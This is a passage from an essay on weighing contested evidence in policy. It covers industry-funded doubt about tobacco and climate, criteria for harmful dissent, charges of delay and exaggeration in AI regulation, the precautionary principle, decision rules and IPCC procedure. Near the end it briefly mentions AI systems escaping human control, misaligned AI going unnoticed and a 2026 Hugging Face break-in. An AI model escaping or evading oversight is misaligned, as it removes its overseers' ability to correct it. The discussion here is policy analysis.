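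Biddle and Leuschner also describe how politicians used a single dissenting paper. In 2003 Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick published an attack on the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann and two colleagues that shows northern temperatures rising steeply in the twentieth century. Biddle and Leuschner say the critics had used an incorrect version of the data, and climate scientists quickly dismissed the paper. Senator James Inhofe still cited it against a bill to cap emissions. In 2005 Representative Joe Barton, who chaired the House energy committee, sent Mann a letter demanding lists of funders, computer code and a history of his research. Barton had no power to compel an answer, but the letter took up a good deal of Mann's time and he had to hire lawyers. McIntyre and McKitrick may have been entirely sincere, but politicians who wanted delay could use their paper either way. The politicians'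 public acts are weaker evidence of intent than the tobacco memos.

### Telling harmful dissent from honest dissent

Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent can be legitimate even when someone with a financial interest pays for it. Scientists often set out to obtain a particular result, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that a desire for money or fame can help science because it spreads researchers across more approaches. Someone who cared about profit and not at all about truth would be a different matter, but outsiders can rarely show that a person has no other motive.

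Biddle and Leuschner look instead at inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim. If scientists wrongly call bisphenol A harmful, its manufacturers bear most of the cost. If they wrongly call it safe, the people exposed to it do. Dissent from a hypothesis impedes science, on their account, when all of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
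2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those two sets of risks fall largely on different people.

Severe consequences affect the progress of science because they give powerful people a reason to promote bad research. Physicists can ignore a poor paper against Einstein because no politician will use it against them. Miller finds that the tobacco industry's dissent meets all four conditions. These are meant to be sufficient but not necessary for dissent to be harmful, so dissent that fails one could still be harmful.

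The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think the conditions miss too much harmful dissent. As Miller reports their argument, denying that HIV causes AIDS is plainly harmful, but it does not favour producers, because it goes against the interests of the companies that sell AIDS drugs. They also point out that scientists often disagree about whether anyone has violated a standard. For example, Biddle and Leuschner fault a later paper by McIntyre and McKitrick for discarding a real pattern in the data as though it were noise, but whether a pattern is noise can be the very point in dispute. An outsider who applies the second condition may therefore just be accepting the majority's judgement.

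Their larger worry is that any such test will silence useful critics. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, they call the targeting of dissent "both misguided and dangerous". Furman, reviewing their book *The Fight against Doubt*, notes for example that a rule against scientists with financial stakes would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry.

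Michael Siegel, a tobacco opponent who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, criticised anti-smoking groups for making inaccurate claims about secondhand smoke. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Siegel reports that people responded by accusing him of taking tobacco money and that a policy discussion list expelled him. The accusation must have seemed plausible, because the industry really had paid other critics for decades.

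Miller tries to repair the account by treating dissent as inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, if accepting it would distribute the risks of error unfairly, or if its standards of evidence fall outside a workable range. The seven-day ladybird experiment fails the last test regardless of who paid for it. The fairness test is harder to apply, because some people who deny that HIV causes AIDS believe the drugs cause the illness, and so regard treatment as the unfair risk. In such cases, Miller would adopt whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. That works for AIDS, where nearly all experts agree, but it doesn't help much when experts are divided.

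De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather rebuild trust in scientists. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa consulted AIDS dissenters because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism, and Furman estimates that 330,000 avoidable deaths followed. Furman argues that the dissent would not have mattered without that mistrust. But rebuilding trust is slow, and a legislator may have to vote next month. A reasonable compromise is to apply the criteria to studies rather than people. A committee can disregard an experiment that used rats insensitive to the substance being tested and still let the person who ran it testify.

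### Charges of delay and exaggeration in AI

These criteria are hard to apply to AI catastrophe. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions concern dissent from a hypothesis, usually a widely held one, but experts disagree about AI catastrophe and have no established standards for estimating its probability. The fourth condition is also hard to apply because extinction would kill the companies' owners too, although they would keep the profits until then.

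Casper and colleagues think that demands for evidence are delaying AI regulation much as they delayed action on tobacco. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues print a passage from Lofgren's letter beside Singer's 1990 argument and a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, and invite readers to guess which is which. But an honest person facing weak evidence would write much the same sentences. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported on the dangers of smoking, whereas nobody had comparable evidence of AI catastrophe in 2024.

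Casper and colleagues' better argument distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or admit outside assessors. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence. A company therefore has a much weaker case when it asks for more evidence but opposes the rules that would generate it. Companies can object that the paperwork is a burden and may lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that the burden is comparatively light, and that any stricter laws would result from people finding the new evidence persuasive.

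They also found that a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president. A later note acknowledged that some affiliations were unlisted but did not name them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't refute the argument that costly policies need strong evidence.

The opposite charge is that companies and safety groups exaggerate the danger to gain power, funding or rules that suit them. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make a version of this charge, arguing that companies can use technical claims about safety to steer oversight towards voluntary standards. Tobacco offers a partial precedent. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document shows that tobacco companies promoted voluntary agreements they knew to be ineffective,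 to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. However, they did not do this by exaggerating the dangers of smoking.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that talk of extinction distracts regulators from surveillance, disinformation and other present harms. One of them is a vice president at Google, which might prefer that regulators focus on some of these risks rather than others. They consider most of the people raising the alarm sincere, so their complaint is about the effect of the warnings and doesn't show that anyone exaggerated for gain.

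| Charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies demand impossible evidence to delay rules | Private acceptance of a danger that the company disputes in public; a standard of proof that rises whenever someone meets it; opposition to reporting rules | The company names in advance the evidence that would change its position, and changes it when the evidence arrives |
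| Companies or safety groups exaggerate the danger for gain | Private estimates far below the public ones; lobbying for rules that only the largest companies can afford; publishing alarming results and withholding reassuring ones | People with nothing to gain reach similar estimates independently; the group publishes corrections that weaken its own case |

Neither Casper and colleagues nor Richards and colleagues present anything like the tobacco memos. The absence of such records is only weak evidence of innocence, since lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in documents that an opposing lawyer might find. Both charges could also be true of one company, which might dramatise a distant catastrophe to seem important and then demand proof when a legislature proposes a rule that would take effect next year.

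Proving a motive would not show how large the danger is. Even if Siegel was right that anti-smoking groups overstated some effects of secondhand smoke, smoking was still deadly.

### What commenters tell US regulators

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. Critics of industry fear "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by burying the agency in technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short ones, duplicates and unreadable files. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited, scoring 0.81 to 0.86 out of 1 for accuracy against citations the researchers had marked by hand.

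Longer comments cite more, so Tran and colleagues adjusted for length when comparing commenters. They also adjusted for differences between organisations and between proposals. The last column below shows their baseline for business multiplied by each ratio.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Sources cited in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
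| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. This is evidence against information capture through public comments, at least in its simplest form. Tran and colleagues describe the industry's calls for evidence-based policy as a potential delay tactic and see a conflict between those calls and the industry's sparse citations. Their data do not establish this conflict, because they did not check whether the businesses that cited little were the ones that had demanded evidence.

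Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited more than companies did, especially laws and government documents. A company can leave the citing to its association, so the figure for business alone probably understates how much industry as a whole cites. Commenters of several types also cited their own work. Just 38 commenters made 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own organisation. Of these, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

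A citation count is also a crude measure of evidence, because a campaign group can cite thirty papers that all favour one side. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources, what the websites contained or whether regulators took any notice. They call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options, because these groups cited many types of source. But they acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment supported. They also discarded comments as too short, including at least 8,327 from individuals, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary citizens. It also leaves out lobbying and testimony to Congress, where companies may have much more influence.

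### When nearly all the experts have a stake

Preferring disinterested experts doesn't help when there are hardly any. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, examines this problem through the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that critics feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A judge asked to stop such an experiment would want to hear from independent physicists. But CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, has said that half the world's particle physicists do research there, and Johnson describes the rest as their friends and acquaintances. CERN's theory division supplied all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety.

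The case for safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, this one could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate, through a process that nobody had observed. After a prominent physicist questioned that process in 2004, CERN commissioned a new analysis, which relied partly on observations of white dwarf stars. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reports, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

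This looks like a search for reasons to believe what the physicists had already decided, but there is a more charitable explanation. Ellis's confidence rested on cosmic rays, natural particles that have caused violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. It is harder to excuse the instruction, described by CERN's chief scientific officer in 2007, that officials call the probability of disaster zero rather than "very small".

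Even a sincere calculation can be wrong. One of the physicists behind the new analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but such a figure assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster, if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster, if flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one in a hundred chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if it does, the probability of disaster is one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in a hundred million, which is still small but is 10³² times the physicist's figure. These inputs are invented, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. But anyone who tells a legislature that the risk from AI is practically zero, or that catastrophe is practically certain, should also give it an estimate of the chance that their own reasoning is wrong.

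Johnson advises judges to examine things they can assess without knowing physics, such as whether the assessors' careers depend on the answer and how complicated their argument is, since bias can affect a long series of judgement calls but not simple arithmetic. A judge can also compare what experts say about their own field with what they say about others. The physicist Lisa Randall dismissed the collider's risk as "essentially nonexistent", but warned that experts in finance had conflicts of interest and had ignored unlikely disasters. She admitted that she did not quite know how to address the limits of relying on experts.

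AI research has some of the same problem. Casper and colleagues cite work showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them, and many safety researchers depend on funders who worry about catastrophe. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave a committee with few people who understand the subject. But AI experts have interests that favor different conclusions, and they contradict each other in public, sometimes while working at the same company. A committee can therefore have them question one another, which would have achieved much less with physicists who nearly all agreed.

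Questioning will not reveal facts that only the companies know. To get those, a legislature needs something like the process rules that Casper and colleagues propose, which would require developers to document risks and incidents as they arise. Otherwise, outsiders may have to wait for a leak or a lawsuit. Researchers did not publish the first study of the tobacco industry's internal documents until 1995, 41 years after the companies founded their research committee.

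## When contested evidence justifies acting

A legislator may never find out which experts are right, but still has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. That depends partly on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard of evidence

No amount of evidence completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is partly an ethical judgement. Scientists should be very sure before they accept that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. They can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence.

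This is the inductive risk that Biddle and Leuschner used to identify harmful dissent. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas explains that scientists cannot escape it by adopting a stricter statistical standard. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives, where a study finds a harm that isn't there, but more false negatives, where it misses a real one. Reducing both requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

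Hospitals and courts make this trade in opposite directions, an example from Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, so as to miss very few who are. Courts let some guilty people go so as to convict few innocent ones. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real case, it is better on average to act when the probability p satisfies

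p > F ÷ (F + M)

Two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether it is sufficient to act on, because they may weigh the possible mistakes differently. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, doctors should admit anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of having one. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90 percent.

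The consequences of error also matter in work that looks purely technical. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and checked slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer they showed. Classifying doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer and leads to weaker rules, while classifying them as cancerous risks needless regulation. Douglas reports that one re-examination, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. A legislator who saw only the final cancer rate would not know how researchers had classified the doubtful slides.

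Scientists could try to avoid these judgements by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and letting officials decide whether that is enough. Rudner replied that reporting a probability still means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. That does not seem to follow, since people can be 10 percent confident of something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. A more practical reply, illustrated by the rat livers, is that researchers make many small choices early in a study and often cannot work out precisely how much uncertainty each one adds to the final figure.

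Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this. Douglas describes how Hans Bethe investigated a closely related danger, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and found the chance infinitesimally small. She argues that scientists have to think about such consequences because few other people could have thought of this one. Her argument is convincing, but it also means that a handful of physicists decided what chance of destroying the world was small enough, and nobody outside could object.

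Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence someone requires but cannot take the place of evidence. A researcher who dreads extinction can reasonably demand stronger proof that an AI system is safe, but that dread is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Most versions of the precautionary principle share three elements: harm, uncertainty and action. The philosopher Daniel Steel combines them in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his "tripod": if a threat is bad enough and the evidence for it is good enough, someone should take a recommended precaution. The best-known versions specify these elements differently.

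| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions; the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |
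| European Commission, 2000 | Effects inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen | A preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern | Take measures that are proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier ones and open to review, after examining the costs and benefits of acting and not acting |

The Rio version rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, so a government that does nothing because the measure is too expensive still complies. Wingspread requires action, and for lesser harms. It is more sensibly read as requiring a company to provide evidence of safety up to some agreed standard than as requiring proof of absolute safety, which critics often assume and nobody can provide. Requiring this evidence also gives the company a reason to do research, which it may prefer to avoid when its product is legal until someone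 proves it harmful.

The Commission's version is the most detailed about the response. It requires non-discrimination, a test the ban on imported fruit described earlier would fail, and it requires someone to take responsibility for producing the missing evidence. But none of the three versions specifies how probable the harm must be, so two governments could apply the same text to the same AI warning and reach opposite decisions.

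### A threshold for acting

A simple calculation can supply the missing number. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is (1 − r)pL, plus the cost C. The measure pays for itself when it prevents more than it costs, that is, when prL > C, or

p > C ÷ (rL)

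Let L be 10,000 and r be 0.2, so the measure removes a fifth of the risk. L and C can be in any units, as long as they match. The table shows the net benefit of three measures, each considered separately, according to experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

| Expert's estimate | Expected loss prevented | Measure costing 1 (threshold 0.05%) | Measure costing 10 (threshold 0.5%) | Measure costing 100 (threshold 5%) |
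|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | +1 | −8 | −98 |
| 1% | 20 | +19 | +10 | −80 |
| 10% | 200 | +199 | +190 | +100 |

All three experts support the measure that costs 1, two support the one that costs 10, and only the most worried supports the one that costs 100. Experts can therefore disagree widely about a danger and still agree on what to do about it. With these numbers, the median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who put the risk from AI at 0.12 percent, would also have supported the cheapest measure. A committee may make more progress by asking its witnesses which measures are worth their cost than by asking how likely a catastrophe is.

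The example makes agreement look a little too easy, because all three experts accept the same value of r. Some people who are very worried about AI also think that modest measures would achieve almost nothing. An expert who puts the danger at 10 percent but thinks the measure would remove only a thousandth of it expects the measure to prevent a loss of 1, and would refuse to pay 10 for it. The expert who puts the danger at 1 percent, and still believes the measure would remove a fifth of it, would pay. A legislator who heard only that the more worried expert opposed the measure could easily misunderstand why.

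The formula also leaves out who would be harmed. It adds everything together, so it gives the same answer whether the people who profit from an activity would suffer the catastrophe themselves or impose it on others. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) discusses an argument by Petrenko and McArthur, who compare imposing such a risk with playing Russian roulette with the gun at someone else's head. Most people would object to that even if the chance of harm were very low and the prize large.

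The formula also doesn't allow for learning. If better evidence may arrive later, a reversible option has extra value because it lets a government use that evidence. Economists call this quasi-option value. For example, a government that postpones logging a rainforest can still log it next year, but it can't restore the forest once it's cleared. Quasi-option value usually favours caution, but delay can also do irreversible harm. If delaying AI delays the discovery of a medicine, people may die waiting for it.

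A more basic objection is that the formula needs a probability at all. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, distinguishes risk, where we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from three other conditions. Under uncertainty, we know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under ambiguity, people disagree about what counts as a harm or how to compare harms. Under ignorance, we do not know what might happen. Ozone depletion was a case of ignorance, because the mechanism was a surprise and nobody could have included it in a calculation beforehand. Stirling considers it irrational to reduce all of this to one number. Using a range of estimates, as in the table, partly addresses his concern about uncertainty but not the problem of ignorance.

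### Rules that do without probabilities

Some philosophers have tried to state precaution as a rule that needs no probabilities. The best known is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is minimax regret, which selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Sven Ove Hansson compares the two using the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water, and scientists disagree about whether it will work. Hansson assigns the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to animals −5.

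| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Doing nothing is the better choice under maximin, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Adding the iron is better under minimax regret, because it can leave someone at most 5 worse off than the alternative would have, while doing nothing can leave them 7 worse off.

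Neither rule works well on the measures in the earlier table. Maximin rejects even the measure that costs 1, because the worst outcome of any imperfect precaution is paying for it and suffering the catastrophe anyway. Minimax regret is too permissive, since it would accept any measure that costs less than 5,000, half of the possible loss, however unlikely the catastrophe.

Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, decision makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. Buying insurance fits these conditions well. AI fits them less well, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth it might bring, and few of the proposed precautions guarantee anything.

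### Whether precaution forbids every option

Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. Such a principle requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation also creates possible risks, so the principle can forbid both an activity and a ban on it. For example, banning a pesticide may let malaria spread, and slowing AI research may delay treatments that would have saved lives.

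Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the principle in this form. The Rio version applies only to serious or irreversible damage, and in many past cases the dangers of acting and of not acting were far from equal. Steel looked for cases where governments had been too cautious and found that in many supposed examples they had not regulated at all. Where they had, the rules were mostly mild and fairly easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing saccharin. Delay, by contrast, had repeatedly caused lasting harm.

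This history is a good reason to correct a general bias towards delay, but it doesn't settle cases where acting and delaying are both dangerous. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is an example. Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, point out that people cite precaution both for and against developing it, because it might disrupt the climate but humanity might need it in an emergency.

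Steel addresses conflicts of this kind with proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that a consistent version recommends. To find a consistent version, a government sets a safety target and then looks for the lowest standard of evidence under which the principle does not also recommend against the precaution.

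Suppose a government wants to prevent any event that kills a million people, and will act on any scenario that scientists cannot rule out. It must restrict advanced AI, because AI might cause such an event, but it must also reject the restriction, because the restriction might delay a cure that would have saved a million people. So the government raises its standard and requires stronger evidence, such as experimental evidence for each step of the scenario. If the case against AI meets this standard and the case against the restriction does not, the government can restrict AI without contradicting itself. If both cases meet it, or neither does, the principle does not settle whether to restrict AI. Proportionality therefore removes the paralysis in some cases, and in others it at least shows which evidence the two sides need to compare.

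Sunstein also objects that weaker versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, because everyone already agrees that action does not require absolute proof. The tobacco industry's campaign shows that not everyone agrees. Yet Sunstein has proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic risks, and Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar note that by 2021 he accepted some role for precaution.

### The charge of incoherence

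Martin Peterson argues that any precise precautionary principle contradicts other reasonable rules of choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's proofs. One of the results shows roughly that nobody can hold both of these beliefs:

1. When two options could end in the same catastrophe, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, that option is unacceptable (unless the chances are negligible).
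2. In at least one such case, the more dangerous option is acceptable.

Put this way, the contradiction is obvious, and Stewart's proof is interesting because it assumes so little. Peterson had assumed that people can compare the values at stake, whereas Thomas Boyer-Kassem defended the precautionary principle by saying that it matters most when they can't. Stewart's proof doesn't require people to be able to compare those values, or to compare every probability.

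Anyone who uses the threshold calculation has already given up the first belief. The expert who puts the risk at 1 percent refuses to pay 100 for a measure that would lower it to 0.8 percent, and so accepts the more dangerous option because it is cheaper. The proof is a serious problem for people who think avoiding catastrophe always comes first, but not much of one for the Rio version, which asks only for cost-effective measures.

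Stewart considers using both kinds of reasoning, one after the other. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping every option that is best according to at least one permissible set of probabilities, and a cautious rule can then be used to choose among them. If estimates of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent are all permissible for the measure that costs 100, doing nothing is best at 1 percent and the measure is best at 10 percent, so both remain. Under a cautious rule that uses the most pessimistic estimate, the measure is the better choice, because the expected loss including its cost is 900 instead of 1,000. But if someone decides that 10 percent is not a permissible estimate, the measure is no longer best on any of the remaining estimates. The approach is coherent, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which experts' estimates are permissible.

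### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If the loss L is large enough, the threshold probability falls almost to zero. With a loss of 10 billion instead of 10,000, the measure that costs 100 is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds one in 20 million. Anyone could then justify almost any restriction by describing a terrible enough disaster.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but any particular limit is hard to defend. A limit also invites people to divide a danger into pieces small enough to ignore, even though a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks add up to about one in a thousand. Under European law, Davies and Vinders explain, authorities need not quantify a risk, but they must have some scientific reason to fear the harm, because courts will not accept a precaution against a purely hypothetical risk. This seems the better approach, because people can check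 whether there is any evidence for a danger more easily than they can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It bases this on the precautionary principle, the right to life, and general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". That bar is too low, because nearly any disaster one can describe has a non-zero risk. The argument would be stronger if it relied on the estimates themselves. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent, one of the lower figures, is not tiny to anyone who takes such forecasts seriously.

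### A rule of reason or a political choice

The threshold calculation, maximin and Peterson's proofs all treat precaution as a question of rational choice. On this view, anyone with the same probabilities and values should reach the same decision, and explaining it to the public is a separate task. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar disagree, arguing that putting safety before gains is only one rational way to face danger and that heroes do the opposite for good reasons.

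They don't think precaution is a moral rule either. Drivers expose other people to a risk of death without their consent, which they consider morally unacceptable, yet societies permit driving because making it completely safe would cost too much. They conclude that precaution is a political principle, which balances the duty not to endanger people against a community's other aims. A rich country may reasonably reject a farming technology that a country facing famine would accept.

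The calculation can account for the difference between the two countries by giving them different values of C and L, but it leaves open who may choose those values and what the choosers owe to people who would choose differently. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar want each community to debate and settle in advance the form of argument that justifies a precaution. Officials who accept that its conditions hold in a particular case would then have to act. Agreeing on the conditions first would make it harder to adjust the standard of evidence to suit a favoured industry or a feared one.

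EU law already divides the work in a similar way. According to Davies and Vinders, scientists assess the risks, while which risks to tolerate is, within limits, a political choice. The precautionary principle requires decision makers to survey the relevant science as completely as they can before they choose, including the dangers of each alternative. They must also make their measures no more restrictive than necessary and review them as knowledge improves. On this procedural reading, the principle "justifies caution but rarely compels it", which is much weaker than the obligation Druzin and colleagues want to establish.

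Davies and Vinders use this standard to criticise a 2024 report on solar geoengineering by the European Commission's scientific advisers. The advisers examined the dangers of developing the technique but neglected the danger of not having it if the world fails to cut emissions. Reviewers of a proposed pause in AI development would make the same mistake if they assessed only the dangers of continuing. They would also have to consider whether less careful developers elsewhere would catch up, and what people would lose during the pause.

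The procedural reading also has a weakness, because a government can commission an excellent review and then do nothing, and an interested party can keep asking for a more complete one. Stirling, who also regards precaution mainly as a process, replies that it doesn't have to end in a ban. Governments can instead require licences, monitoring or containment, or make companies liable for damage. These options help with deadlock over bans, but someone still has to decide when to end the review.

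I find the political view more convincing as an account of legitimacy.

People who lose an argument about how to value a catastrophe may still accept the decision if they had a say in how to make it. The calculation is better at exposing inconsistency. A legislature that pays 100 to reduce one danger, but refuses to pay 1 for the same reduction in an equally bad and equally likely one, owes its citizens an explanation. The political view is also especially hard to apply to AI, because a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that had debated the risk, and future generations cannot join the debate.

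### The evidence dilemma in AI

Governments that act early on AI have to rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. People use this evidence dilemma as an argument for precaution. The most convincing evidence that AI can escape human control would be an AI system doing so. Precautions might be useless by then, so a government that insists on such evidence is in effect deciding not to act.

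The same argument would support restricting any technology that someone fears, because it treats the lack of evidence as no objection. It does show that demanding proof is unreasonable, but justifying a particular measure still requires some evidence of danger. There is some evidence that AI is dangerous, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, though experts disagree about what it means.

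Governments can also pay for better evidence while they wait. Suppose monitoring costs 1 and, if a catastrophe is coming, has some chance of revealing it in time. The government could then adopt the measure that costs 100 and removes a fifth of the risk, as before. The table shows each expert's best choice and its expected net benefit, ignoring false alarms.

| Expert's estimate | 90% chance of a timely warning | 10% chance of a timely warning |
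|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Monitor (+0.7) | Do nothing (0) |
| 1% | Monitor (+16) | Monitor (+0.9) |
| 10% | Monitor (+170) | Act now (+100) |

All three experts want to monitor first if a timely warning is likely, including the one who would otherwise act at once, but each wants something different if it is unlikely. The dilemma therefore depends heavily on whether danger signs would appear early enough. That question is narrower than how likely a catastrophe is, and researchers can partly test it. Kokotajlo's testimony that the field is poor at noticing misaligned AI, and getting worse, is an argument for acting sooner. The process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend, such as incident reports and outside assessment, are meant to make a timely warning more likely.

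On the political view, a government also has to justify waiting to the people it exposes to danger, and any restriction to the people it restricts. A temporary measure with a fixed review date is easier to defend to both groups than a permanent ban or an open-ended promise to keep watching. Davies and Vinders argue that a permanent decision about geoengineering would be irrational because the evidence will change, and the evidence about AI is changing faster.

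A warning is useless unless somebody acts on it. Experts could not agree about the Hugging Face break-in, and they will probably disagree about the next incident too. If a legislature waits until then to start debating what the incident means, it may lose whatever time the monitoring gained. It would do better to decide beforehand which test results or incidents will trigger the more expensive measure, while nobody yet knows whose product will be involved.

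## How expert panels report agreement and disagreement

If a legislature decides in advance which incident will trigger a costly measure, someone still has to judge whether that incident has happened. Governments often give such questions to an expert panel. When its members disagree, the panel can look for wording that everyone accepts or publish the disagreement. Outsiders' trust in the result depends partly on how the panel makes that choice.

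### How the climate panel agrees on a sentence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988, assesses published research and does no research of its own. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports. Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, and the panel's elected scientific leaders choose among them. In August 2025, these leaders chose 664 authors for the current round from 3,771 nominees. About half of those chosen were from developing countries.

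Anyone who declares relevant expertise can comment on the first draft of a chapter, and experts and governments can comment on the second. The 2021 report on the physical science received 78,007 comments. Its 234 authors had to respond to them in writing, and review editors checked that they did. The panel later publishes the comments and responses. Authors may still reject a good objection, but an outsider can look up the reason they gave.

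Governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Delegates discuss each sentence until nobody objects, and the authors attend to stop any change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Delegates accept the chapters as a whole and cannot rewrite them, so their main power is to soften or delete text in the summary. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had led a chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that delegates had cut about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The cuts did not affect the chapter itself, but few ministers read the full chapters.

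Having governments approve every sentence helps a contested warning, because they then find it awkward to call the summary biased. A government can still leave the panel, though. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from the IPCC.

The authors also have to express how sure they are, and they use two scales. Confidence combines the quality of the evidence with how far the experts agree, and runs from very low to very high. Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a fixed meaning:

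| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

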